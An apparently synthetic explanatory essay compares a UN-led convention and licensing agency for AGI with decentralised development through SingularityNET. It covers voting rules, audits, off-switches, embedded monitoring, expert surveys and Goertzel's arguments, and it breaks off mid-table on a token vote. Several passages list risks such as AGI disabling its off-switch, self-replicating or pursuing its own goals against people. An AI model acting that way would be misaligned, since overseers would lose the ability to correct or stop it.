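# UN-led votes and bottom-up development as ways to govern transformative technology

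## What the two models propose and what each means by democratic

People disagree about who should decide whether and how to build a technology that could affect everyone. One model gives the decision to international institutions, above all the United Nations (UN). In this UN-led vote model, governments debate a technology, vote on it and write rules meant for the whole world. The Millennium Project, a think tank that studies the future, has drawn up the leading plan, for a UN convention and agency on advanced AI. In the other model, bottom-up development, many independent contributors build the technology and make the rules, with no central owner or authority. SingularityNET, a blockchain-based marketplace for AI services, grew out of that idea. Supporters of both models call them democratic but mean different things by the word.

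Both models are meant to replace the way companies now develop the most advanced AI. In *AGI and Democracy*, the philosopher Seth Lazar and the former White House adviser Alex Pascal (2023) write that "a few people at very few companies" are making the choice to pursue it, an arrangement they call self-evidently undemocratic.

The dispute concerns transformative technology, meaning technology able to change the economy, security or human life on the scale of the industrial revolution. Tallberg, Erman and colleagues (2023) point out in *The Global Governance of Artificial Intelligence* that people still debate whether AI belongs in that class with the steam engine and electricity or raises problems of a new kind. Much of the argument is about artificial general intelligence (AGI), roughly AI that can do the full range of human intellectual work. Lazar and Pascal define it as a system that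 can perform any human cognitive function at least as well as the median person. They also quote OpenAI, the company behind ChatGPT, which describes AGI as AI systems "generally smarter than humans". The difference would matter in law, because a system that merely matched an average person at everything would meet the first definition but not the second.

### How the United Nations decides

The General Assembly is the UN's most inclusive body. Each of the 193 member states has one vote and none has a veto, as the Better World Campaign's *UN System, Explained* (2025) notes. Tuvalu, with about ten thousand people, has the same vote as India, with more than 1.4 billion. According to *General Assembly Reforms to Strengthen Its Effectiveness*, a book chapter from Cambridge, the great powers of 1945 most likely accepted this because power was unevenly distributed at the time and the "Big Four"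 wanted a UN that would not challenge their national prerogatives. That fits the rest of the design, because equal voting does little to constrain a great power in a body that can mostly only make recommendations.

Under Article 18 of the United Nations Charter, the organisation's founding treaty, most questions need a simple majority of the members "present and voting". Important questions, including recommendations on international peace and security, need two thirds. If every state voted yes or no, the thresholds would be 97 and 129 votes. In practice they are often far lower, because the United Nations' *Rules of Procedure* treat a state that abstains as not voting. In the session that began in September 2025, one procedural decision passed by 56 votes to 17 with 63 abstentions, according to United Nations records. The 56 votes in favour were 77% of the votes that counted, but came from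 only 29% of the members.

The Assembly's resolutions on matters outside the UN itself are recommendations and do not bind states. A few of its decisions are binding, including those on the budget, elections to UN bodies, and the admission or expulsion of members, according to the Guide to Humanitarian Law's *General Assembly*. A state that falls two years behind on its dues can lose its vote, but a state that ignores a resolution about a technology faces no comparable penalty. Such a resolution has political and moral weight, which comes from the number of governments that support it.

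For that reason, diplomats have long preferred consensus to voting. In the Assembly, consensus means that a text passes without a vote. It does not require unanimity, because states can state reservations and still go along with the text, but any state can end it by requesting a vote. The United Nations' *How Decisions are Made at the UN*, a guide for student conferences, explains the preference on practical grounds, saying that states are less likely to carry out a resolution they did not vote for. According to the guide, roughly 80% of resolutions are adopted by consensus.

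That figure now looks dated. On one day in December 2025, the Assembly adopted 41 resolutions from its economic and financial committee, all by recorded vote, according to the United Nations' *General Assembly Adopts Texts of Its Third, Second, Sixth Committees*. Denmark, speaking for the European Union, regretted that states had forced votes in the social and humanitarian committee on almost all the texts that used to pass by consensus. The United States said it had negotiated only where it saw a chance to advance its own priorities. One of the 41 resolutions, on information technology for development, passed by 181 votes to 2, with the United States, home to several of the leading AI companies, voting against. Some resolutions still pass by consensus, including all 14 from the legal committee, but in March 2026 even a resolution on International Coffee Day went to a vote, passing 150 to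 1 with one abstention, according to the Swiss Federal Department of Foreign Affairs' *UN General Assembly, 80th session* (2026).

When the Assembly fails to reach consensus, its members can still vote. Some other international bodies require consensus, meaning a decision passes only if no participant formally objects, so one government can block it.

States that want binding rules write a treaty. Under the United Nations' *Vienna Convention on the Law of Treaties* (1969), a state consents to be bound through a formal act such as ratification. A treaty in force binds its parties and creates no obligations for any other state without that state's consent. (A treaty rule can also bind other states if it becomes customary law, which depends on states in general accepting it as law.) A treaty can therefore win a large majority without binding the states it would affect most. In July 2017 a UN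 conference voted 122 to 1, with one abstention, to adopt a treaty banning nuclear weapons, according to the United Nations' *Conference to Negotiate Legally Binding Instrument Banning Nuclear Weapons Adopts Treaty*. By December 2026, 75 states had ratified it, according to WPXI's *UN conference urges nuclear nations to ensure human control of all weapons*, an Associated Press story. The treaty is law for its parties, but it binds none of the nine nuclear-armed states, which all stayed away from its first review conference.

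The Security Council is the one UN organ that can give orders, because all members agree in Article 25 of the Charter to carry out its decisions. It has fifteen members, and once it finds a threat to the peace it can impose economic sanctions or authorise force. A decision needs nine votes, and any of the five permanent members (China, France, Russia, the United Kingdom and the United States) can veto it. If a veto blocks the Council, the General Assembly may take up the matter but can only make recommendations. Tallberg and colleagues describe AI development as concentrated in a handful of corporations in the United States, China and Europe. So the United States and China, whose companies a binding UN order on AI would mainly constrain, could each veto it. Except when the Council is taking enforcement measures, the Charter also bars the UN from intervening in matters "essentially within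 the domestic jurisdiction of any state", and a government could well argue that a laboratory on its own soil is such a matter.

### How development without an owner works

Bottom-up development relies on some technical and legal practices rather than a charter. The oldest is open source, in which programmers publish their source code under a licence that lets anyone read, run, change and redistribute it. Contributors who dislike where a project is going can copy the code and develop it separately, which is called forking.

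An AI model needs more than code because its abilities lie in its weights, the numerical parameters, often many billions, that are set during training. Training a large model is expensive, but running or adjusting a finished one costs much less. A developer who publishes the weights therefore gives away most of the value of the training and cannot take back the copies people download. *Democratising AI* (Seger et al., 2023) describes many intermediate arrangements between publishing the weights and keeping the model inside the company. Weights also sometimes leak without the developer's consent.

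A single organisation can build a model and then publish it, but some projects share the building too. More than a thousand volunteers helped build BLOOM, an open language model. Other projects try to do without an owner and run on a blockchain, a shared record that many computers keep synchronised so that no single party controls it. People who hold the network's digital tokens may then vote on its rules. In this practice, called token voting, votes are usually counted in proportion to holdings, as at a shareholders' meeting, rather than one per person, as in an election.

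"Decentralised" can describe either governance or development, and decentralised governance does not ensure decentralised development. Tallberg and colleagues apply the word to governance. They call trade centralised because one institution, the World Trade Organization, is central to governing it, whereas many overlapping bodies share the governance of the internet. By that measure, they find that global AI governance is already strongly decentralised. Yet a few corporations do most of the AI development.

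### Four things called democratising

Much of the disagreement between the two camps comes from different uses of the verb "democratise". Seger and colleagues found people using "democratising AI" to refer to four different goals.

Democratising use means that more people can use the technology, for instance because it is cheap or needs no expertise. Democratising development means that more people can help to design and build it. Democratising profits means spreading the money it earns beyond the firms that control it. Democratising governance means spreading influence over decisions about whether to release a system, what it may do, and who answers for the harm.

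The first sense dominates everyday use. *Understanding "Democratization" in NLP and ML Research* (2024), a study of how AI researchers use the term in their papers, found that the main goals were wider access and use. Three quarters of the papers that mentioned democratising something stated no goal for it, and 59% did not explain how it would happen.

Stable Diffusion, an image generator that the company Stability AI released in 2022, shows why the senses of "democratic" need separating. Anyone may download the model, run it at home and change it, so by the standards of use and development it is about as democratic as software gets. But Seger and colleagues observe that it was the company that decided to release it. Nobody can undo that decision, and neither the artists whose pictures helped to train such systems nor the people whose faces users might put into fake photographs had a vote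 on it.

The goals can also conflict. If the public, after hearing the evidence, preferred to keep a dangerous model closed, publishing it would democratise development but override the public's decision. Seger and colleagues give governance precedence because someone has to settle such trade-offs. In *Democratic AI is Possible*, Ovadya, Redman and colleagues (2024) likewise argue that democratising AI in the proper sense requires governing it democratically, and they propose a ladder of milestones for judging how democratic a given decision process has become.

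A defender of bottom-up development can fairly reply that formal governance is only as good as the body that governs, and that access gives people power no committee can later withdraw. Someone who has a copy of the weights can keep using them without a vote. This is a serious point about freedom from control but a weaker one about collective choice, because each person with a copy decides alone and the consequences may fall on other people.

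### Three electorates and four questions

A vote is democratic only with respect to some group of voters, and the proposals do not agree on the group.

In the UN-led vote model, the voters are states, and the case for the model rests on inclusion. *Governing AI for Humanity*, the 2024 report of the UN AI Advisory Body, an expert group set up by the Secretary-General, looked at seven prominent AI initiatives outside the UN. It found that seven countries were parties to all of them and 118, mostly in the global South, were parties to none. A General Assembly vote would include all 118, but only through their governments. A delegate from an elected government represents its people indirectly, and a delegate from a dictatorship may not represent them at all, yet their votes count equally.

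Lazar and Pascal instead want the citizens of democracies to decide whether to build AGI at all, before anyone discusses safety rules for it. Citizens can do this through elections and parliaments, or through a citizens' assembly. Such an assembly is chosen by lottery to mirror the population, and it hears evidence, deliberates and makes recommendations.

In bottom-up development, the electorate is the contributors who write the code, lend the computers or hold the tokens. They have a direct say and often know the technology better than any diplomat. But Seger and colleagues think contributors have a weak claim to legitimacy because they selected themselves, and it is hard to see how a thousand volunteers could speak for the millions of people their model might affect. Any of these electorates can also use weighted voting, which gives some participants more votes than others, for example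 by population, investment or tokens.

Four questions make it possible to compare cases as different as atomic energy and internet standards.

1. Who has a say?
2. How do they make the decision?
3. Whom does it bind?
4. What happens to those who refuse?

The second question covers who sets the agenda as well as how votes are counted. Companies now invite the public to comment on how their AI should behave, but Lazar and Pascal warn that such democratic inputs fall short of democratic control, because the companies have already set the agenda and decided where input is welcome.

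The fourth question tends to expose a weakness in each model. A state that votes against a resolution, or never ratifies a treaty, remains legally free to carry on, and if that state is the one with the technology, the agreement covers only states without it. Contributors who lose an argument in an open project can fork it and leave, which is a better option than most political minorities have. But a person who wanted nobody to build the technology has no way to refuse, because they have no project to leave.

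Most real proposals combine the two models. The UN AI Advisory Body recommended a scientific panel, a twice-yearly policy dialogue among governments and other interested parties, and a small AI office in the UN Secretariat. In the same report, it called for shared resources, including open models, and for a way of developing AI that is "bottom-up, cross-domain, open and collaborative". Lazar and Pascal would keep private laboratories under deep democratic oversight and build a public one beside them. In such combinations, different groups make the rules and build the technology, so each of the four questions may need one answer for the rules and another for the building.

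## The proposal for a UN convention and agency on AGI

Jerome Glenn, who heads the Millennium Project, developed its plan for the UN in a book, *Global Governance of the Transition to Artificial General Intelligence* (2025), and in a report by an expert panel he chaired in 2025. Ben Goertzel, the founder of SingularityNET, wrote the book's foreword.

The panel worked for the Council of Presidents of the UN General Assembly (UNCPGA), a group of the Assembly's former presidents founded in 1992. The Council has no formal part in the Assembly's decisions. The futurist David Wood likens it to Britain's House of Lords in *Governance of the transition to AGI* (2025), on the blog dw2, but the Lords have more power because they can delay legislation. The panel's nine members, none of them from Africa, included Yoshua Bengio and Stuart Russell, two prominent AI researchers who warn that people could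 lose control of AGI, and Lan Xue, who chairs China's national expert committee on AI governance.

The panel defined AGI as AI that matches or exceeds human performance on most cognitive tasks. Glenn's earlier studies used a narrower definition that also required the ability to edit its own code and act autonomously. Glenn treated these as stages in *Artificial General Intelligence* (2026), a May briefing for the Council. Early AGI equals or surpasses people at diverse cognitive tasks, and some people say it already exists. Middle-stage AGI, which he expected in two to five years, rewrites its own code and improves itself. In the last stage, AGI becomes superintelligence beyond human control. A licensing law based on the first stage might apply to products already on sale, while one based on the second would apply later and to fewer companies.

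### What the panel recommended

The panel's report, which also appeared in Dutch as *Governance van de overgang naar kunstmatige algemene intelligentie (AGI)* (2025), calls for a General Assembly session on AGI, where governments would consider four proposals.

The first is a global observatory that would track progress towards AGI and give governments early warnings. It would draw on the work of the UN's existing scientific panel on AI.

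The second is an international system for certifying AGI as secure and trustworthy. The report never describes this system. The text under that heading is a single sentence on the need for robust governance structures, repeated from an earlier section, apparently by mistake. Glenn later described the system in *Why AGI Should be the World's Top Priority*. Certifiers would verify that an AGI system is aligned with human values, stays under control and does not deceive people, and that its developers work securely.

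The third is a framework convention, a treaty that sets out shared goals and leaves detailed rules to later agreements called protocols. The convention would sort AGI into levels of risk. Lower levels might need only common standards or licences, while governments might move riskier work into joint research facilities. It would also define "red lines or tripwires", limits that developers must not cross or warning signs that trigger action.

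The fourth is a feasibility study for a UN agency on AGI. People often suggest modeling such an agency on the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), which inspects civilian nuclear material. Glenn thinks an AGI agency would have a much harder job because AGI, unlike uranium, could rewrite its own code and be smarter than humans.

The panel asked governments only to study the creation of an agency. It also left open how the convention's members would vote. The details of how the system would work come from an earlier document, the Millennium Project's *Requirements for Global Governance of Artificial General Intelligence* (2024).

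### How one system would get a licence

Under the Millennium Project's requirements, a company that had built an AGI system would have to prove in a safety audit that the system was safe and aligned with recognised values before selling it. Auditors would examine the training material for bias. The company would also have to build in software that pauses the system when it does something unexpected, and ensure that the system could not operate its own power switch without an agreed procedure.

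The company's own government would then decide whether to grant a national licence. Its licensing office would rely on an independent audit and check computer security and staff vetting.

At the third step, the UN agency would certify the country's licensing procedure. On this reading, no UN official would normally examine the company's system before its release. But the requirements also include "UN certification of a national license", which suggests that the agency would approve each licence. That would let the UN block individual products, whereas certifying only the procedure would leave the decision with national governments.

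Once the system was in use, software embedded in it would report continuously to the national regulator, which would be linked to the UN agency. Authorised inspectors could visit unannounced, and the agency could check the code at random. Users would have to keep a log, like an aircraft's flight recorder, from which investigators could reconstruct a decision. If the company kept breaking the rules, its government and the UN agency could together intercept its chip deliveries and restrict its electricity.

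The audit is the weakest step. The panel wrote that leading developers have no viable proposal for preventing the gravest risks with high confidence. If that is right, no company could honestly pass, and a strict audit would in effect ban AGI until safety research caught up. If the auditor were lenient, the UN would be approving a system that nobody could vouch for. One expert in the Millennium Project's survey asked what could count as proof of alignment when people cannot prove one another's alignment. Another thought it nearly impossible to audit training data that may run to trillions of tokens (the fragments of text from which a model learns). A third suggested starting with a few clearly unacceptable behaviours, such as self-replication and advising terrorists on bioweapons, which would at least give the auditor something definite to check.

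Wood, who helped write the questions for Glenn's study, now prefers an open ban. In *The biggest blockages to successful governance of advanced AI* (2025), a review on dw2 of Glenn's book, he argues that governments should first pause the development of any AI that could lead to self-improving AGI. He put the chance of such a pause at about two thirds, while one reader who replied put it at 1%.

The proposal also has gaps in licensing and enforcement. The licensing scheme covers only non-military systems, so an army could build AGI without a licence. The sanctions depend on governments cooperating, and a government that wanted its national champion to win would be unlikely to cut off the company's electricity. Other countries could still withhold chips, but only if they made them.

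### Why Glenn wants the United Nations to do it

The panel listed six outcomes it wanted governments to prevent. Five are harms: an irreversible loss of control, new weapons of mass destruction, attacks on infrastructure such as power grids, an extreme concentration of power, and AGI that pursues its own goals against people. The sixth is the loss of the benefits that well-managed AGI might bring, such as cures for cancer and an end to poverty.

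Glenn and his colleagues give three main reasons for handling these dangers internationally. One is that the effects cross borders. The Millennium Project points out on its project page, *Global Governance of the Transition to Artificial General Intelligence*, that an AGI released by one actor could affect everyone, for example through financial markets or military deterrence. Even a country that regulated its own companies perfectly would still be exposed to what companies in other countries did.

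Another reason is the race between developers, which in Glenn's account can happen without anyone being greedy or reckless. Company A believes it is more responsible than company B, so it feels a moral duty to reach AGI first. Companies B, C and D each believe the same about themselves, so they all speed up and may cut corners on safety. A company that slowed down alone would believe it was letting a less responsible one get there first, so it needs a rule that also restrains its rivals. Glenn sees the same logic between armed forces.

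Third, the panel thought it especially important for every nation to be represented, and saw only the UN as well placed to provide that. The Millennium Project likewise warns that AGI governance will fail if only "a small circle of experts and powerful states" design it.

Only the third reason calls for a body that includes every country. The first two make a good case for common rules among the countries that can build AGI, but few countries can. The United States and China could agree on many things without the other 191 members of the UN. In September 2026 they were discussing a system for notifying each other of AI incidents serious enough to threaten national security, according to *AI leaders to brief UN*, a Reuters story in The Straits Times.

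### The costs of a single institution

Peter Cihon, Matthijs Maas and Luke Kemp examined this kind of plan in *Should Artificial Intelligence Governance be Centralised?* (2020), using the history of international bodies for trade, the environment and security. One advantage they found is that a central institution can have political power that scattered bodies lack, because states find it harder to ignore the one recognised authority on a subject. It is also more efficient, because a small country with a handful of diplomats can send someone to a single forum but cannot follow dozens of separate AI initiatives.

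Cihon, Maas and Kemp also described three problems with central institutions. First, they are slow, and get slower as they grow. About twenty countries completed the first round of postwar trade talks within months in 1947, but the round that began in 1986 involved more than 120 and took over seven years. Second, central institutions adapt badly to change, and if the only institution fails or falls under the influence of those it regulates, no other exists to take over. Third, strict rules keep states away, so negotiators who want every state to join tend to weaken the rules. In the Paris Agreement on climate change, they left national emissions targets non-binding partly so that the United States could join without a Senate vote. Cihon, Maas and Kemp concluded that much depends on design, and that locking in a poor central institution could be worse than having many separate ones.

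Glenn acknowledges that international agreements take years to design and put into effect, so he writes that governments should start now. His November 2025 slides, *AGI Governance and the United Nations*, gave them three years, until late 2028, to put in place both an international agency and national licensing. In May 2026 he forecast that AGI that improves itself could arrive between 2028 and 2031, so even if every government kept to the timetable, the agency might begin work only as the first such system appeared.

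Glenn also replies to two other objections. Some critics call new UN machinery premature because nobody has yet shown what existing UN agencies cannot handle. Glenn thinks this is short-sighted because, at the usual diplomatic pace, many forms of AGI could spread across the internet before any rules existed, making the rules irrelevant. Others fear that regulation would stop innovation. Glenn answers that licensing and an agency might take years to set up, and that nothing is stopping innovation in the meantime. That is true of the years of negotiation, but these critics are worried about what happens once licensing starts.

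The plan for avoiding brittleness is mostly aspiration. The panel wanted flexible protocols, and the Millennium Project lists agility among its requirements for the agency without explaining how the agency would achieve it. A participant in its survey more concretely suggested majority decisions with no national veto and an expiry date on every rule.

The framework convention is the plan's best answer to the trade-off between broad membership and strict obligations, because states could join a general treaty first and accept stricter protocols later. Nearly every state joined the 1992 framework convention on climate, but the United States never ratified the 1997 Kyoto Protocol, which added binding targets for rich countries. So the trade-off returned once the obligations became binding. Glenn complains that decades of warnings about global warming have produced no international system able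 to turn it around. He takes this as a reason to begin early on AGI, but it is also a reason to doubt that a framework convention would work.

He finds more hope in the Cold War, when shared fear of a nuclear arms race led to agreements to manage it. But some of the most important agreements, including those limiting American and Soviet missiles, were between two governments, so they are better evidence that rivals can negotiate than that the General Assembly should run the negotiations.

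A new UN institution might also fail to end the existing fragmentation. Fair Observer's opinion article *The UN's New AI Panel* (2026) raises the possibility that the UN sets one standard while democratic alliances and industry groups set others. The article still supports an emergency session on AGI.

### What 229 experts made of it

In the first phase of its research, before the Council's panel met, the Millennium Project gathered the views of a wider group of 55 AGI experts and public figures on 22 questions. According to its report *International Governance Issues of the Transition from Artificial Narrow Intelligence* (2023), the researchers took some of these views from existing online statements rather than interviews.

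The second phase was a Delphi survey, a method in which experts see one another's arguments and can change their answers. This one ran online from 15 November to 31 December 2023, and participants could come back as often as they liked to read comments and revise their own. In all, 338 people from 65 countries signed in, and 229 of them answered at least one question. (Glenn's later essay gives 299 raters from 47 countries, perhaps a slip for 229.)

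Participants first scored possible rules and powers, and they rated rules for the AGI higher than powers for the agency. Three quarters gave a 9 or 10 to the rule that an AGI must not disable a human-controlled off-switch, and 74% did so for the rule that it must identify itself as AI. The measures that would help enforce the plan were among the least popular. National licensing got a 9 or 10 from 39% of participants, intercepting the chips and electricity of repeat offenders from 38%, and continuous auditing through embedded software from 29%.

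They then rated how effective five models of global governance would be.

| Model | High or very high | 50/50 | Low or very low | Ratings |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A body of governments, companies, academics and civil society, with narrow AI systems doing much of the monitoring | 90 (50%) | 54 | 35 | 179 |
| A UN AGI agency in the lead, with some tasks going to the UN's telecommunications and development bodies and the World Trade Organization | 85 (46%) | 54 | 45 | 184 |
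| Decentralised emergence of AGI "that no one owns", through many developers such as SingularityNET | 84 (45%) | 57 | 46 | 187 |
| The most powerful AI chips in a few internationally supervised centres, with equal access for treaty members | 75 (42%) | 41 | 64 | 180 |
| A UN AI agency with one division for narrow AI and another for AGI | 78 (41%) | 63 | 49 | 190 |

The two models in dispute received almost equal support. Participants who favoured the UN considered it the only feasible place for worldwide cooperation, or thought governments would trust it more than the alternatives. Its critics called it slow, bureaucratic and political. One pointed out that governments had struggled to control land mines and biological weapons, which inspectors can at least see and count, and expected AGI to be much harder to control.

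Supporters of decentralised development argued that publishing large models would keep their evolution visible, so that others could quickly build defences against harmful uses. They wanted governments to regulate applications, not the underlying technology. One opponent wrote, "No ownership means no accountability." Another foresaw a class system among AGIs, with many weak open ones and a few powerful corporate or state ones. Several people commented that decentralised development would happen whatever governments did. This is more a forecast than an endorsement, and it may have influenced some of the scores.

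The model with international computing centres drew the most opposition, with 64 low or very low ratings. It most resembles the Baruch Plan, the 1946 American proposal for international ownership of atomic energy. One participant objected that countries outside the treaty could still build unregulated AGI.

None of this can settle which model is better. The Millennium Project recruited people through its national branches and other contacts, and they chose whether to take part. Glenn is listed as a participant. About 39% of participants came from Europe, 22% from North America, 17% from Asia and 3% from Africa, and 76% of those who gave their gender were men. Even in a random sample of this size, a gap of one percentage point between two models would not be meaningful. Participants also rated each model separately, so the same person could score the UN agency and SingularityNET equally high.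 Most importantly, they rated how effective each model would be, and someone could consider a model effective but illegitimate.

The survey is more useful as a collection of arguments, which Delphi studies are good at gathering. It also seems to have influenced the plan, since Glenn's later essay calls for a "UN multi-stakeholder AGI agency", which combines the two highest-rated models.

### The call for a special session

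All four of the panel's proposals were meant to begin with a General Assembly session on AGI. Glenn's network had already asked for one in September 2024, in the Millennium Project's *Open letter to the President of UNGA* (2024), which had 230 signatories. The Millennium Project's *High-Level AGI Expert Panel makes recommendations for the United Nations* (2025) reports that the President of the General Assembly had formally received the panel's report by May 2025, and that official briefings would follow in the coming months.

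In March 2026 the Club of Rome, a think tank best known for its 1972 report on the limits to economic growth, published another appeal. It had more than thirty signatories, including Glenn, according to the Club of Rome's *Global thought leaders call for emergency UN General Assembly session* (2026). In the Club of Rome's *Open letter to the President of the UN General Assembly*, the signatories asked the UN to send the report to all member states and brief them on it. They also wanted the UN's scientific panel on AI to set up a working group on AGI. The Assembly had appointed the panel's members by 117 votes to 2, according to UNRIC's *General Assembly Appoints Artificial Intelligence Panel*.

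Two months later there was no such group. In his May briefing, Glenn quoted an explanation from Bengio, who co-chairs the scientific panel. Bengio said that most of its members were much more worried about current harms, inequality, human rights and the concerns of the global South, and that some, including ordinary academics as well as members with ties to industry, resisted discussing risks they considered hypothetical. This complicates the argument that AGI should go to the UN because everyone has a say there, since people from many countries may decide that something else is more urgent.

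The letters also went to people who cannot grant the request on their own. Under Article 20 of the UN Charter, the Secretary-General convenes a special session when the Security Council or a majority of member states asks for one. The Assembly can also set a date itself. Glenn's May briefing therefore listed a request from member states as a next step, along with a possible further round of letters. It also listed items that depended less on the Assembly, including a draft treaty from the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit that campaigns on the risks of AI, and model licensing laws that national parliaments could adapt.

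AI reached the top of the UN's agenda in September 2026 at the annual debate of world leaders and in the Security Council, rather than in a special session. Secretary-General António Guterres called for more oversight. Less than an hour later, President Trump told the Assembly that the United States "totally rejects any attempt to construct a globalist scheme" to control AI, according to *Is it 'killer robots' or 'super intelligence'?*, an Associated Press story on Boston 25 News. Other governments could still hold a special session without American support, but the United States would not have to join any resulting convention.

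## SingularityNET and the case for AI that nobody owns

Ben Goertzel, a mathematician by training, has worked on AGI for more than thirty years. In *The crusade against the oligopolies*, an essay for the London newspaper City AM, he writes that running SingularityNET takes more of his time than building his own AGI software. He wants to prevent a few people with selfish aims from controlling advanced AGI. Developers on SingularityNET offer AI programs that can use one another's services with no owner in charge. Goertzel hopes this will let "a vast network of people" control thinking machines.

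### How small advantages compound

Goertzel begins his argument with Per Molander's book *The Anatomy of Inequality*, which is about how inequality arises even when nobody cheats. Molander imagines people who bet against one another repeatedly. In many such games, the players who can afford an occasional large loss win more on average.

Suppose a bet costs 10 coins and has an even chance of paying back 30, for an average gain of 5. Someone with 1,000 coins can take every such bet and will almost certainly grow richer, but someone with only 10 has an even chance of losing everything on the first and may sensibly decline. A small difference in early luck can therefore grow until, as Goertzel puts it, one participant owns essentially everything.

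He sees the same process in AI, where a few companies that depend on advertising revenue employ what he considers a disturbing share of the field's PhDs. A failed experiment that might give one of these companies a bad quarter could put a start-up out of business.

Regulation can make this worse. Goertzel lists regulatory capture, in which companies gain influence over their regulator, as one of the forces that add to the compounding. He does not explain how it would work in AI, but it could happen through the Millennium Project's licensing plan. A safety audit costing several million dollars would be a small expense for Google but could force a volunteer project to shut down. Large companies would also have the staff to advise the regulator on what the audit should contain.

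Goertzel proposes that participants create their own kinds of money and cooperate in new markets, where the established companies have no head start. He is encouraged by the examples of Linux, the open-source operating system, and the open internet.

This is the weakest step in the argument. Molander's process needs only a small random advantage to start, and a new currency creates many, since some people buy it earlier or at a lower price than others. Goertzel himself complains that a few technically inferior cryptocurrencies, controlled by a fairly small number of parties, have captured most of the market. Advantages in a game compound unless some rule keeps reducing them, such as a tax on winnings or a limit on votes.

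US Senator Bernie Sanders has proposed that OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI pay a one-time 50% tax in shares, which would go into a public fund (Fortune, 2026). In *The Public Should Own Half of the Big A.I. Companies*, he argues that AI is built on humanity's collective knowledge, so the wealth it generates should benefit humanity. Goertzel replied in June 2026. He opposes government ownership and wants AGI to come from open-source, decentralised collaboration, as Miller (2026) reports in *Ben Goertzel Critiques Government Control of AI Companies*.

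Sanders would mainly democratise the profits from AI, while Goertzel would democratise its development. Goertzel's own reasoning about compounding lends some support to Sanders's plan, although a one-time tax would even out the players' positions only once. Only Americans would own the fund, but they would get their stake by being citizens, whereas people usually have to buy tokens.

### Open code and bans that would fail

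Goertzel argued against leaving AGI to a chosen few before SingularityNET existed. In *Nine Ways to Bias Open-Source AGI Toward Friendliness*, Goertzel and Pitt (2012) compare a top-secret installation staffed by hand-picked people with an open project like Linux. They distrust self-appointed elites who claim to know what is best for everyone, "even if they are genuine saints". They also doubt that secrecy would reliably protect the work, because someone could corrupt the group's leaders or take the work by force, or a member could defect with it. In an open project, outsiders can at least look for flaws in the code.

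Goertzel and Pitt admit that terrorists could fork an open project and build something terribly destructive. They take some comfort that much dangerous knowledge is already public and terrorist groups make little use of it. They suggest that people who join such groups can rarely turn published science into working machines. This is less comforting with AGI, which could supply the missing engineering skill. Goertzel and Pitt describe their preference for openness as an intuition and write that neither approach is a panacea.

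Goertzel and Pitt were more confident that governments would not ban AGI. They thought that after an "AGI Sputnik moment", an achievement that convinces the public that human-level AGI is within reach, some countries might stop work, but others would continue for the economic benefits while diplomats were still negotiating. To ban AGI before such a moment, governments would have to decide which products count as steps towards it, and they would hardly give up search engines or military planning software. A workshop of a dozen AGI experts had tried to devise tests for progress towards AGI and reached no definite conclusion. Goertzel and Pitt also thought a failed ban could be far riskier than none, since it would shift the work to countries less concerned with ethics.

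They expected a secret AGI project to be much harder to detect than a nuclear test, but the most capable models now depend on enormous data centres, which are difficult to hide. Training on scattered computers could change that. Their point that AGI is hard to define has held up better, as Glenn's changing definitions show.

### Whose values the AI would learn

Another reason Goertzel wants many people involved is that he expects human values to keep changing, and he thinks a participatory network is the most likely way to get AGI that evolves with them. An AI built for one company or army might instead keep serving the goals its owner gave it.

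Goertzel and Pitt propose giving AGI goals drawn from what they call coherent blended volition, a compact set of values that combines the most essential elements of different people's views. For example, if half of a town wants a road through the park and half wants the park left alone, an average of their views might be a narrower road that pleases nobody, while a blend might be a tunnel. Everybody must agree that the blend includes enough of the essence of their own view.

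Goertzel and Pitt contrast their proposal with one from Eliezer Yudkowsky, a writer on the dangers of AI, in which software would work out what people would want if they knew more and thought faster. They would rather have people work this out together. Their model is a method used in South Africa to help end apartheid peacefully, in which opponents explored possible futures in great detail.

Goertzel and Pitt's condition, if applied to all of humanity, comes close to requiring consensus among eight billion people, and they do not explain what happens when one group refuses. It also has little in common with token votes on a fixed proposal. They wanted long exchanges between people who disagree deeply, and complained that the internet sorts people into like-minded groups. They also suggested collecting evidence about values from social media and virtual worlds, where one person can pose as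 many.

As extra protection, they imagined a community of AGIs with similar ethics that could correct any member that went wrong. They conceded that this would not work if one member suddenly became far more intelligent than the rest. Goertzel is still optimistic but not certain. In a debate with the podcast host Liron Shapira, which Shapira published as *Ben Goertzel Wants to Build AGI Even FASTER*, he said a superintelligence might well converge on compassionate values even if it started out "kind of nasty", but added that he had not quite managed to convince himself of this.

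### A global council with emergency powers

Goertzel objects to central authority only when nobody can change or replace it. In the City AM essay he writes that decentralisation is "not intrinsically a good thing" and can work better or worse than centralisation, depending on many factors. The 2012 paper discusses an "AGI Nanny", an AI that would police the world to prevent the premature creation of superintelligence and later give up its power. This would be far more centralised than anything in Glenn's plan. Goertzel and Pitt saw no reason in principle why it could not succeed, but they asked how such a system could come to power ethically.

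Goertzel, who wrote the foreword to Glenn's book, has also helped to write a plan for global institutions with Smitsman and other colleagues. Their *Participatory Framework for a Global AGI Constitution* treats AGI as a global commons. It recommends a Global Governance Council to oversee AGI worldwide and a Global Ethics Council to advise that council on risks and human rights. Scientists, civil society, developers and governments would take part, along with advocates for the Earth's ecosystems. The framework also calls for binding international agreements against the military use of AI and for cooperation with the UN and the International Court of Justice.

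The Governance Council could be given powers to intervene if there is a clear and imminent threat to public safety or critical infrastructure, or if an AGI intentionally violates human rights. The articles on the Council don't establish who would judge whether a threat is imminent, or who would have the physical means to shut a system down. They require a "transparent democratic process" for forming the Council but don't specify who votes or how.

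In another article, Smitsman and colleagues call for ethical standards to be in place before anyone disables a potentially harmful superintelligence, so that this step can be weighed against the risks of "allowing new intelligence to evolve". A council that took this seriously might hesitate to use its emergency power.

For ordinary decisions, the framework recommends participatory tools, including blockchain-based ones. SingularityNET and its partners have used such tools for several years, so their record gives some idea of how this might work.

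### The vote to merge

SingularityNET's token holders have voted on major decisions since at least early 2021, when they approved a move from the Ethereum blockchain to Cardano's. More than 90% of the vote was in favour, according to AMBCrypto's *SingularityNET initiates Phase 2 of migration to Cardano*.

In March 2024, SingularityNET formed the Artificial Superintelligence Alliance with two other blockchain projects, Fetch.ai, which builds software agents, and Ocean Protocol, which builds tools for sharing data. The three planned to merge their tokens, AGIX, FET and OCEAN. Their leaders announced the deal before asking token holders to approve it, so holders could accept or reject it but could not vote on alternatives.

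Fetch.ai's token holders voted twice, for five days each time, according to Valopers' *ASI-01* (2024) and *ASI-02* (2024), two pages on a website that tracks the network's votes.

| | Start the move to a new token, 2–7 April | Merge AGIX into it, 8–13 April |
|---|---|---|
| Yes | 247,049,552 FET (99.81%) | 240,798,390 FET (99.55%) |
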